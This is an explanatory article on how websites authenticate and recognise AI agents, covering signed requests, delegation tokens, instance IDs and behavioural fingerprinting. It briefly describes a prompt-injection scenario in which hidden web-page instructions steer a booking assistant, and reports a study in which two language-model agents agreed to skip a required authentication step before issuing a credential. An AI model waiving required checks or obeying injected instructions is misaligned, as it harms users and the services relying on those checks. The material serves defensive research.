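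Attribution usually stops at the fourth row because anyone can register a domain for a few euros. A fraudster who owns cheap-fares.example can publish a key there and sign every request correctly. When a signature leads to chatgpt.com, a site can name the company behind it only because it already knows who owns chatgpt.com. An agent can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

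An honest, well-known operator can still send harmful requests. If hidden instructions on a web page steered Ana's session towards the business-class seat, the assistant would sign that purchase like any other. The airline could at least rule out an impostor who lacks the key and ask the operator about the request.

When an assistant runs in a cloud browser, the address that appears may be the browser company's rather than the operator's. Anchor Browser, which rents out cloud browsers, writes that it signs the traffic from every session with its own key. If Ana's assistant ran there with no other signature, the airline would learn that the request came through Anchor but nothing about the assistant's operator. The draft allows the operator and the browser company to sign the same request separately, but the two signatures do not show that one authorised the other.

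The charter of the IETF group writing the standard, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers AI agents that act for end users but excludes authenticating the users themselves. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person, because websites could then use it to track that person. Proof of Ana's approval would have to come from another credential.

### What a missing signature shows

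Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, which might come from a person, a bot or an agent and need not be an attempt to hide anything.

Suppose 100 of the airline's 1,000 visits come from agents and 20 of those agents sign. Of the 980 unsigned visits, 80 come from agents, or about 8 per cent. The airline would have estimated 10 per cent before looking for signatures, so a missing signature barely changes the estimate. If 95 of the 100 agents signed, only 5 of the 905 unsigned visits would come from agents, or about half a per cent. An unsigned visitor would then very probably be a person, and the few unsigned agents would be more likely to have a reason for not signing. So the rule fits a web where few agents sign, and it would become less accurate as more of them did.

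The rule also has an exception when a visitor claims to be a particular agent. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in MIT's AI Agent Index, ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends. An unsigned request that claims to come from it therefore deserves suspicion, although a proxy may have removed the headers, as OpenAI notes in its advice to websites. The same inference would be wrong for Google-Agent, the name under which Google's own agents visit websites, because only some of its requests are signed, according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*.

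The IETF group's charter also excludes techniques for distinguishing people from bots that don't take part, so the airline must find unsigned scrapers by other means.

### Agent cards and registries

A key directory contains almost nothing except keys. If the assistant floods the airline with fare searches, the airline also needs to know what the agent is for and whom to contact. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a second file, the Signature Agent Card, in which the operator describes its agent. The one for Ana's assistant might read:

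```
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/card",
  "client_name": "Travel Assistant",
  "contacts": ["mailto:bots@assistant.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://assistant.example/.well-known/
               http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "rfc9309-compliance": false,
    "purpose": "booking travel",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
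  }
}
```

The "client_id" is the card's own address, which must match the address the airline fetched it from, and "jwks_uri" gives the address of the keys. The last entry gives the expected request rate, which is one per second on average and at most five. Other optional fields give the agent's usual User-Agent line, its name for robots.txt, its IP addresses and the pages it normally visits.

Two of the fields concern Cloudflare and Perplexity's 2025 disagreement. The "trigger" field is "fetcher" if a user started the request and "crawler" if the program scans sites on its own. The "rfc9309-compliance" field records whether the operator promises to follow robots.txt, and if it is missing, sites should assume that the operator makes no such promise. With a card, Perplexity could have declared its position in a form that software can read, but the card wouldn't have shown whether Perplexity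 kept to it. Guerreiro and colleagues stress that everything in the "web_bot_auth" part is the operator's own claim, and they forbid sites to treat it as verified behaviour.

A registry is a text file that lists agents, one per line. Each line holds a card, or the address of a card or key directory. Anyone could run a registry, for instance in a public code repository, or keep one private and require a login. The airline might rely on a travel industry association's list instead of examining every assistant itself, much as many sites now rely on Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The listing would be only as reliable as the association's checks, since the file format does not require any. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that someone may add things they don't own to a registry.

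The proposal is less mature than the signature draft. Its October 2026 revision is still an individual submission by its three writers, who have not yet settled a format for the request rates or written the main privacy guidance. They also assume that the signature draft forbids the label that would let a Signature-Agent header lead to a card, although the draft's September version defines it.

### Certificates as an alternative

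Before it turned to signed requests, Cloudflare proposed "cryptographically verified bots" that would identify themselves while setting up the encrypted connection, in a position paper for an IETF workshop.

In an ordinary TLS connection, the airline's server presents a certificate, a signed document that links its domain to a public key, and Ana's browser checks it. In mutual TLS, or mTLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Companies often use mTLS between their own machines. It is awkward on a public website because the server has to ask for the certificate and cannot tell which visitors have one. Cloudflare's proposal, request mTLS, would let a bot signal in its opening message that it is willing to identify itself, so the server could ask only those clients for a certificate.

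A certificate ties the proof to a live connection. Someone who copied one of the assistant's requests could not reuse it elsewhere, whereas a copied signature works until it expires. Its disadvantage is that the proof reaches only the server that decrypts the connection. If Cloudflare decrypts the airline's traffic and forwards it, the airline's own server never sees the assistant's certificate, but it can still receive the three signature headers.

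Request mTLS also requires changes to the encryption software in both the agent's browser and the website. Signatures only add headers, which websites and the companies that handle their traffic already read. Meunier and Major give this as a reason to stay out of the encryption layer. Like a signature, a certificate wouldn't show the airline whether the operator is honest or whether Ana consented.

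### From proposal to working-group draft

On 15 May 2025, Cloudflare presented both methods together and opened a closed beta. That day, Meunier (2025) wrote to the IETF's HTTP working group about two drafts on signatures, one for the key directory and one for the overall design. On 1 July, Cloudflare began accepting signatures as a way to join its verified bots. According to DataDome, OpenAI started signing its agent's requests on 25 July.

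The IETF set up a working group for Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. The group planned to submit its technical standards for final review by April 2026 and a guide to good practice by August. It missed the April date, and adopted the signature draft as a group document only on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's document history. The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July meeting has no item on request mTLS. It gives forty minutes to signatures and forty to a proposal for anonymous bot authentication, which would let a bot prove something about itself without revealing which bot it is.

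Early versions of the design allowed a signed request to omit the Signature-Agent header and identified the sender by its key. Later revisions required the header and identified the sender by the address in it. They also added a label before the quoted address, as in sig1="https://assistant.example", so that a site can match each signature to its own address when a request carries more than one signature.

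The September text is still an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone renews it, and its details may change again.

### Who signs and who checks

The companies' documentation in late 2026 shows them following different versions of the draft.

| Company | Role | Form of the Signature-Agent header |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs requests from ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Plain address, as in the older drafts |
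| Google | Signs some Google-Agent requests, as an experiment | Labelled address, as in the current draft |
| Cloudflare | Checks signatures for the websites it serves | Accepts only the plain address |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how website owners can admit the company's signed traffic. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which run or protect other companies' websites, check its signatures automatically. The *Web Bot Auth* guide from Fingerprint, a bot-detection vendor, lists Amazon's cloud service as another supporter of the protocol, and names Browserbase and the AI agent company Manus among the companies that sign their requests.

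According to Cloudflare's documentation, a request with a labelled address will fail its check. The current draft, from September, requires the labelled form, and Google sends it, so an operator that followed the draft would fail at one of the largest verifiers. Google's signed requests should fail there too, unless Cloudflare's software is ahead of its documentation. That is quite possible, since Google writes that the major bot-detection services support the protocol. OpenAI's older format is safer for now, because the draft still lets sites accept it.

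Cloudflare also asks operators to register their key directory before it will treat their bots as verified. Meunier and Major wanted agents and websites to need no earlier contact. Registration with Cloudflare restores part of that step, although one registration serves all of Cloudflare's customers. It is also one source of the worry that a few companies could become gatekeepers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains the company's "signed agents" category with a case much like Ana's, in which a user asks an agent to book a flight to New York. Cloudflare's directory entry, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, marks the product as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it, so a site that trusts OpenAI's signature still has to decide whether to trust OpenAI's customers.

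A website can also check signatures itself, as the ticket seller SeatGeek does for ChatGPT's requests. Small errors in its engineers' implementation made genuine signatures fail. For example, the signed path must leave out everything after the question mark, and the checker must read the order of the signed components from each request instead of assuming it. The engineers found the errors by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's published software and comparing the text it produced with their own, line by line.

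## How can an agent show which instance it is and whom it acts for?

When SeatGeek verifies a signature from ChatGPT's agent, it learns that the request came from OpenAI's service, but not which user wants the ticket. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes such services as intermediaries, because a server sees the service but not the user. As Rijo (2026) summarises the company's reasoning in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, a website could once block a proxy and ask its users to switch it off, but that stops working when most visitors come through agents. Cloudflare gives no figure for agents' current share of traffic.

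Ana's airline can likewise trace the 900-euro order to assistant.example, but to settle the dispute it also needs to know which session placed the order and what Ana had allowed. An instance ID would identify the session. To establish what Ana had allowed, the airline needs a delegation, which is a grant of limited authority that it can check.

### An ID for each running copy

In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues proposed IDs for AI systems, each made up of an identifier and a set of attributes. They suggested writing the identifier as a system name followed by an instance name. The identifier for Ana's morning session might be travel-assistant-4.2:8f31c07e. Every copy of the assistant shares the part before the colon, which changes if the operator switches to another model. The part after the colon belongs only to Ana's session.

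Attributes are any information that could help someone decide how to deal with the instance. Chan and colleagues would start with a system card (a document describing what the system can do and how it performed in tests), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. An operator could show some attributes only to certain parties. A system prompt, for example, might reveal an attempt to disable the model's safeguards, but it might also contain the user's private information.

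The links between instances help most with attribution. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to run telephone scams. The agent creates sub-agents, perhaps at several AI companies, which make the calls. If the telephone company stores each calling agent's ID, the police can follow the link from a sub-agent to the original agent and then ask the company that ran it for the user's name. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might identify the user anyway by tracing IP addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

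The operator has to decide when a new instance begins. A new chat gets a new ID. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a saved chat keep its old ID when the user reopens it, since earlier incidents in that chat still matter. If a user regenerates an answer and continues both versions, each version gets its own ID, with a link to the conversation they branched from. A user could escape the link by pasting the old conversation into a new chat. The operator also cannot see what happens outside its service. If Ana wrote a program that combined the answers of two rented assistants, neither operator would know a third system existed.

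People who run agents on their own computers have no operator to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites.

Access tokens can't replace such an ID because each token works at only one service. In their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues add that a token cannot link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. But even a reliable instance ID would not show the airline that Ana had set a limit of 200 euros.

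### A delegation token for the Lisbon flight

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a website to be able to check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. They build on two standards that most websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets one service reach a user's account at another without the user's password, as when a calendar app reads an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds login, in which a provider such as Google issues an ID token, a signed statement of who the user is.

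In their design, Ana logs in with her provider and registers the assistant there. The airline then receives three tokens. One is Ana's ordinary ID token, which identifies her. Another is an agent-ID token, which identifies the assistant and can describe its limitations. South and colleagues show why describing limitations matters with the example of a doctor's agent that can read only text. The agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials, so the portal treats it as able to use everything there, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent then makes a diagnosis without the video.

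The delegation token is new, and it records what Ana allows. An illustrative one for her flight might read:

```
{
  "delegator": "ana@login.example",
  "user_id_token": "sha256:7c1e...",
  "agent_id_token": "sha256:b09a...",
  "service": "https://airline.example",
  "action": "buy one ticket",
  "limits": {
    "to": "LIS", "date": "2026-12-04",
    "stops": 0, "max_total": "EUR 200.00"
  },
  "expires": "2026-12-01T12:00:00Z",
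  "revocation": "https://login.example/revoked/58213"
}
```

Ana signs all of this with a private key, which her phone might hold. The two strings that begin with "sha256" are digests of the other tokens, so nobody can substitute a different user or agent. When the assistant tries to buy the business-class seat, the airline's server makes these checks:

1. It verifies Ana's signature on the delegation token and the provider's signatures on the other two.
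2. It computes the digests of those two tokens and compares them with the ones that Ana signed.
3. It confirms that the token is meant for this airline, has not expired and does not appear on the provider's list of cancelled tokens.
4. It compares the order with the limits. The seat costs 900 euros and the maximum is 200, so it refuses the sale.

Without a token like this, Ana would have to put her card number in the assistant's instructions and tell it to stay within budget. The limit would hold only as long as the model followed it. With the token, ordinary software at the airline enforces the limit, regardless of the model's output or any instructions it picked up from a web page. If the airline sold a seat above her limit, Ana could show that it had received the limit. The token would not stop a hijacked session from booking the wrong flight for 150 euros if that flight met Ana's conditions.

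The weak point is translating Ana's sentence into the token's fields. South and colleagues think that plain-language instructions are too ambiguous to be the only control, and that most people won't write formal rules. They propose having a language model translate the instruction and the user review the result before it takes effect. If the model wrote 2,000 instead of 200, Ana would have to notice. They also warn of prompt fatigue, in which people who see too many approval requests grant them without reading. Some instructions, such as "find somewhere nice to stay", have no obvious translation into formal rules.

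The airline must also interpret the fields the same way Ana's provider does, but South and colleagues note that permission languages are often specific to one environment. Theft is easier to deal with. If the agent-ID token names a public key, the airline can ask the assistant to prove that it holds the matching private key, which a thief who copied only the tokens could not do.

### Adding a sub-agent

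Suppose the assistant delegates a search to a fare finder that another company runs at fares.example. *AI Identity* (2026) explains why ordinary OAuth handles this delegation badly. OAuth's designers assumed that a person would be present to consent and that authority would pass once, from one application to one server. An agent that uses OAuth unchanged either replays the user's token, which makes it indistinguishable from the user, or relies on an API key with very broad permissions.

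OAuth already has an extension for this, RFC 8693, which the IETF published in 2020. With it, an agent can exchange one token for another. The fare finder sends Ana's login provider the token that it received from the assistant, together with its own credential. The provider decides whether to allow the handover and issues a new token:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
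  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "search-fares",
  "exp": 1796116200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://fares.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" }
  }
}
```

"Iss" is the provider that issued the token, "aud" is the server that should accept it, and "exp" is the expiry time, here ten minutes past nine. "Sub", the subject, is the person whose authority the agent uses. "Act" is the actor claim. Its outer entry identifies the party now acting, the fare finder, and the entry nested inside identifies the party that acted before it, the assistant. A third agent would add another layer. If the airline keeps this token in its records, it can trace a request from the fare finder back to the assistant. The log described in *Auditable Agents* lacks this link.

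Under RFC 8693, a server deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are listed only for information. So the airline should not admit an unknown fare finder just because it trusts the assistant behind it.

The chain includes only the handovers that the provider saw. If the assistant gave the fare finder its own token, the airline would think it was dealing with the assistant. The actor claim also lists names but not the terms of each handover. Ana gave the assistant permission to search and buy, and the assistant passed on only permission to search, but the airline sees only the final "search-fares" permission.

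*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would require the receiving server to validate every link in the delegation chain. No step could add permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey designs that build this rule into the token. Some use macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. Nobody can remove a restriction once it is added. The assistant could add "search only" and "ten minutes" before handing its token to the fare finder, which could not remove either.

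Cancelling a delegation is harder than granting it. If Ana withdraws permission at 9:05, the fare finder may still hold a token that works until 9:10. Short-lived tokens limit the damage, but the provider has to issue them more often. Sharing agents makes cancellation harder still, because the same fare finder may also work for her employer's travel system. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme, VERA, that treats delegations as a network of links. When someone withdraws one link, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain of permission still leads to it.

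### Five credentials and who vouches for them

An airline that receives any of these credentials has to ask what it connects and whose word it is taking.

| Credential | What it ties together | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token with an actor claim | A user's account, the software acting for it and a set of permissions | The login provider |
| Workload identity | A running program and a key | The platform that runs the program |
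| Decentralised identifier with verifiable credentials | A key and statements about its holder | Whoever signed each statement |
| Payment mandate | A person's approval and a purchase or spending limit | The person who signed it |
| Hashed User ID | Requests to one website and one account there | Cloudflare |

Workload identity shows which program is running, but not which user it acts for. Its best-known form, SPIFFE, gives each program in a company's data centre a name, such as spiffe://assistant.example/browser-7, and a short-lived certificate. The platform checks which program is asking before issuing the certificate, so nobody has to store a password in the code. The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is working on how to carry these identities from one system to another.

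Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE identifies the running machine or container, not the model inside it. If the operator replaced the assistant's model, the SPIFFE name would stay the same. One program may also serve Ana and then somebody else. A workload name is therefore an instance ID in Chan and colleagues' sense only if the operator starts a separate program for each session.

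A decentralised identifier, or DID, needs no login provider. The agent's owner generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a document that the identifier leads to, often on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Anybody can create thousands of DIDs, so an identifier alone shows only that the same key holder has come back. Verifiable credentials add signed statements about the holder, for example that a travel association has inspected the assistant. South and colleagues see a privacy advantage in this, because an agent can disclose only the statements that a transaction needs. However, OAuth has well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens, and verifiable credentials would need more work to match it.

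The airline still has to decide which issuers to believe. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, now TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. One analysis found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those it did not. Blockchain developers propose registries that would record an agent's reputation alongside its identity, as in the Ethereum standard ERC-8004. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for agents, of which only two had reached final status, though developers often use drafts.

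Payment companies need evidence that a customer approved a charge, which is the issue in Ana's dispute. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If Ana is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If she wants the assistant to buy later without her, she signs an intent mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price. A signed cart mandate for a 900-euro seat would be strong evidence against her claim, while an intent mandate with a 200-euro limit would support it.

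Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, an agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to a shop with HTTP message signatures, the technique behind Web Bot Auth. The signature indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the request can also carry details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. The shop can therefore tell that Visa has approved the agent, but evidence of what the customer wanted has to come from other records. Cloudflare, which is entering the same market, has announced wallets that would give agents an identity and let them buy data and content within set limits (Cloudflare, 2026).

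*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can produce a valid signature after its owner has withdrawn its authority, or for a transaction that differs from the one a person approved. Blackburn and colleagues are executives of ChainIT, which sells a system to prevent this, but the problem is real. Total budgets are especially hard to enforce. Suppose Ana allows 300 euros for a whole trip, and at the same moment one sub-agent tries to spend 190 on a flight and another tries to spend 180 on a hotel. Each checks the budget, finds 300 euros available and pays, so the total comes to 370. The airline and the hotel could each enforce a limit on their own sale, but neither sees the other's. Blackburn and colleagues propose that one system reserve the money before authorising each payment, then issue a credential that works once, for that exact transaction.

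### Cloudflare's Hashed User ID

Cloudflare's approach needs nothing from the agent. When someone logs in to a site that has switched the feature on, Cloudflare computes a hash of the username they enter, a scrambled string that does not reveal the name. The same username on the same site always produces the same string. According to Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username itself.

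Suppose that hundreds of the airline's customers use the same assistant and one of them keeps reserving seats and cancelling them. All their requests carry the assistant's signature, so blocking it would shut out everyone. The airline could instead write a rule against that customer's Hashed User ID. Rijo reports that Cloudflare now recommends using the ID this way. Lee describes the ID's original purpose as catching fraud, for example by showing that one account has logged in from several countries in a day. An attacker can change IP addresses easily, but needs more effort to keep creating believable accounts.

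The Hashed User ID works only when the visitor logs in, so a guest booking would have none. It differs from site to site, which prevents sites from using it to track Ana across the web but also prevents the airline and the hotel from using it to match their records of her. It also identifies an account, not an agent. If Ana books one flight herself and her assistant books another with the same login, both requests have the same ID, and only the assistant's signature, if it has one, distinguishes them. The ID doesn't record what Ana allowed the assistant to do. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* documentation lists the feature as an early release for large customers that buy its bot management.

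### What happened when language models ran the checks

All these schemes assume that somebody performs the checks. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, tested what happens when a language model performs them. They built two separate domains, like two companies, with two agents in each. In each domain, one agent issued credentials to the other. The two agents that received credentials then had to authenticate each other across domains, each by proving control of its identifier and presenting a credential from its own domain's issuer.

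Ordinary software tools created and verified the signatures, since a language model cannot do that arithmetic reliably. The model decided everything else, including which message to send, when to call a tool and whether the other side had done enough. Its only instructions were a description of the steps in plain language. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues chose this design because a model can interpret free-text statements that a fixed program couldn't.

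The paper reports 100 runs of the issuing process per model in each domain, and 10 runs of the cross-domain meeting per model. It mentions five OpenAI models but names four (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller version of each), so there were at least 840 runs. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself while a credential was being issued. Although their instructions required both sides to authenticate, the two agents agreed that checking one side was enough, and the issuer handed over the credential.

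One lapse in at least 800 issuing runs is a low rate, and newer models would probably do better, but these agents had no reason to cheat. An attacker could keep asking for a credential and try many arguments that a check was unnecessary.

Ordinary failures were much more common. GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run within one domain and across the two domains, but few within the other, although the instructions were almost the same. Agents forgot data they had already received, or waited for messages that never came. Sometimes a model misspelled or dropped a field while copying a credential, and the signature check rejected it. Those errors wasted time but gave nobody unauthorized access. The skipped authentication was more dangerous because no software enforced that step.

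Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to handle credentials in ordinary code and leave the model to decide when to start a conversation, which credentials to share and how to interpret their contents. That should also be faster, because calls to the language models took nearly all the time, while looking up identifiers and running the tools took less than 1 per cent. In Ana's assistant, the harness would check credentials and the model could not waive the check.

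### Where the standards stand in late 2026

RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, is finished, but it doesn't specify what an agent's name in the actor claim should refer to. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at IETF 127 in November 2026. They discussed how loosely people have used OAuth's client identifiers, which sometimes mean a piece of software and sometimes one running copy of it. If assistant.example refers to the whole product, the actor claim doesn't distinguish Ana's session from anyone else's. Sub-agents raise the same problem, because it is unclear how much a website needs to know about each one.

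The same meeting included a session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF holds to explore a topic, often before deciding whether to set up a working group. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use the available mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as inventing them. For example, an airline may not need Ana's name to confirm that somebody authorised a purchase, and collecting it anyway would reduce her privacy.

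Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition on 5 November to take its own proposals to standards bodies. Rijo notes that Cloudflare did not name the members.

Two widely used protocols partly address this question. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent connects agents to one another. Zhou and Zhang write that both standardise how the two ends of a connection authenticate, but that their permissions are coarse. For example, a permission might let an agent use a booking tool without limiting it to buying one seat to Lisbon for up to 200 euros. Finer controls come mostly from research proposals.

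In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that includes agent identity. In a NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose trying out existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, but leave cases like the airline's for later. For now, the airline can honour Ana's spending limit only if her login provider or a payment company gives it a token that the airline's software can process.

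## Can an agent be recognised by how it behaves?

Many bookings that Ana's airline receives will carry neither a signature nor a delegation token. The airline can still compare a visitor's traffic and actions with those of agents it has observed before. Three research groups tested this on browsing agents in 2026. Their classifiers recognised known agents well, and in two cases almost perfectly, when the test visits resembled the training visits. Two of the groups also changed the task or the harness between training and testing, and their scores fell sharply.

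### What a website can observe

| Layer | What the site can record | What mostly shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The encryption methods a browser offers and their order; the settings it sends for HTTP/2, which carries several requests over one connection | The browser's network code and the computer it runs on |
| Headers | Which headers arrive, in what order, and whether they agree | The browser and the software that controls it |
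| Browser settings | Screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores | The computer, owned or rented |
| Timing | Gaps between requests and between actions | How long the model takes to respond, and pauses in the harness |
| Interaction | Typing, scrolling, pointer movement, choices | The harness and the model |

The airline collects browser settings and interaction data only through the script on its pages, so those rows are empty for a simple crawler that doesn't run scripts.

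Connection details often reveal more about the computer than about the agent. The order in which Chromium offers encryption methods depends on whether the processor has special circuits for one of them, AES. Kang and colleagues found that Browser Use and Skyvern offered AES first, while AutoGen, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually offered another method first. They attribute the split to the machines that ran the agents, so moving Browser Use to a different computer could remove this difference.

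Headers are most useful when they contradict one another. Browsers add headers that describe each request, including what it is for and where it came from. A request for an image embedded in a page must come from a page, so a header that gives it no origin is a sign of automation. Browser Use broke such rules in 89 per cent of its requests, and the other five agents never did. In 93 per cent of AutoGen's requests, two headers named different browsers. Skyvern's headers were the closest to a person's.

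Browser settings can be just as odd. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. On a Mac where four other agents reported Los Angeles time, Skyvern reported New York time and a larger screen than the Mac had.

Timing differs because the model has to process the page before each step, and harnesses call the model at different points. AutoGen calls its model for every action and had the longest gaps between actions in Kang and colleagues' test. ChatGPT acted in quick bursts with long pauses between them.

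### Why agents type, scroll and click differently

A harness can carry out an instruction to type "Lisbon" in several ways. Wang and colleagues recorded these:

| Visitor | How text gets into a field |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes it with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reports a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V |
| Atlas (OpenAI's browser) and Comet (Perplexity's) | Trigger a paste by program |
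| Claude for Chrome | Fills the whole field in one step; if told to type, leaves less than a millisecond between keys |
| Browser Use | Clears the field, then simulates keys about 5 milliseconds apart |
| Skyvern | Inserts all but the last 20 characters at once, then types the rest about 10 milliseconds apart |
| Manus (Meta's agent) | Simulates keys, holding each for about 53 milliseconds |
| People | Type much more slowly and less evenly, often pressing the next key before releasing the last |

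Browser Use and Skyvern are open source, so Wang and colleagues could check their measurements against the code. For Skyvern, the two matched. Browser Use's code leaves 18 milliseconds between keys, but the website measured about 5, probably because the browser queued events and then processed them in bursts. So the delay a website measures can differ from the one fixed in the harness.

How an agent scrolls depends on how it reads the page. An agent that is given the page's underlying structure can find a button that is off the screen and jump straight to it. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll down in steps and check each new view. Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped, while ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Claude and Comet scrolled in short bursts. Browser Use did both.

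None of the seven agents moved the mouse pointer smoothly. Their pointers jumped straight to the target before each click, whereas people's left a continuous trail. This probably isn't true of AI agents in general, because Kang and colleagues recorded pointer movement between clicks for the versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT that they tested.

Agents also make different choices. Kang and colleagues tested agents on a page with a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs. The researchers think that these four list the pages before they start, which makes the last one easy to leave out, while AutoGen and Browser Use decide step by step.

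### Three experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the seven products in the table above. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for a product and posting in a forum. Every visitor got a private copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers always knew whose data they had. The human visitors were 56 students. Each visit produced 418 measurements of browser settings and 50 of behaviour. The researchers trained classifiers on 80 per cent of the visits and tested them on the rest.

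A classifier using browser settings alone had an F1 score of only about 0.8, mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude reported identical settings when they ran on the same Mac. Atlas ran only on the Mac, so the classifier learned to associate those settings with Atlas and labelled the other two as Atlas as well. Using behaviour alone, the score was above 0.99, but each agent had repeated the same three tasks more than 300 times each, so the test visits were very similar to the training visits.

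Kang and colleagues gave six agents the same instructions for visiting seven pages, and ran each agent 30 times. They also collected visits from 30 people and 30 sessions from each of three traditional crawlers. For each layer, they trained a classifier on 29 runs of every visitor type and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every run had been used for testing.

| Layer | F1, all classes | F1, Gemini only |
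|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Connection | 0.74 | 0 |
| Headers | 0.79 | 0 |
| Interaction (without crawlers) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of zero means the classifier identified no Gemini runs correctly. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT had almost identical connections and headers, which Kang and colleagues think may come from shared infrastructure. The three agents' mouse and keyboard patterns differed enough to tell them apart.

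Scores would probably be lower on a real site. One behavioural measurement records which test pages a visitor opened, and four agents always skipped the same page, which helps identify agents on this website but probably not on others. All the human visits came from the researchers' own laptop, to protect the participants' privacy. The classifier recognised people from connection data with an F1 of 0.97, but it may partly have been recognising the laptop. That score fell to 0.84 when Kang and colleagues removed measurements that could reveal the computer or its network.

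Wang's and Kang's groups compared whole agents. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could tell which model an agent was using. They ran 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots. Each model tried 1,050 tasks, made up of two sets of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon. A script recorded clicks, keys, scrolls and page changes. The researchers deliberately ignored headers and IP addresses, and assumed that the site already knew the visitor was an agent.

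The paper's headline F1 score, 0.96, is its best result, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one of the Wikipedia task sets. The average over all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task set, and about 0.75 overall. The lowest score was 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets. Random guessing among 14 models would score about 0.07, so behaviour clearly helps identify the model, but the classifier still made many mistakes.

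Identification also gets harder as the number of candidate models grows. The average F1 was about 0.97 with only two possible models, and it fell steadily to between 0.74 and 0.78 as the researchers added the other twelve. A website that has to consider hundreds of combinations of model and harness should expect even lower scores.

Since all the models shared a harness, the differences had to come from the models and the servers running them. Timing was the strongest clue, especially the pause before the first action and how much the later pauses varied. Where the model clicked and how often it followed links also helped. A model's skill didn't seem to affect how easily it could be identified. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88 per cent of one set of Wikipedia questions correctly and was identified with an F1 of 0.69. UI-TARS, a small model designed for operating screens, answered 3 per cent correctly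 and was among the easiest to identify, with an F1 of 0.90.

### What happens when conditions change

| What changed between training and testing | F1 with no change | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Task, using behaviour only (Wang and colleagues) | Above 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Task, on the same website (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Website (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
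| Harness, with six models (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.21 |

None of these drops involved an operator trying to disguise an agent.

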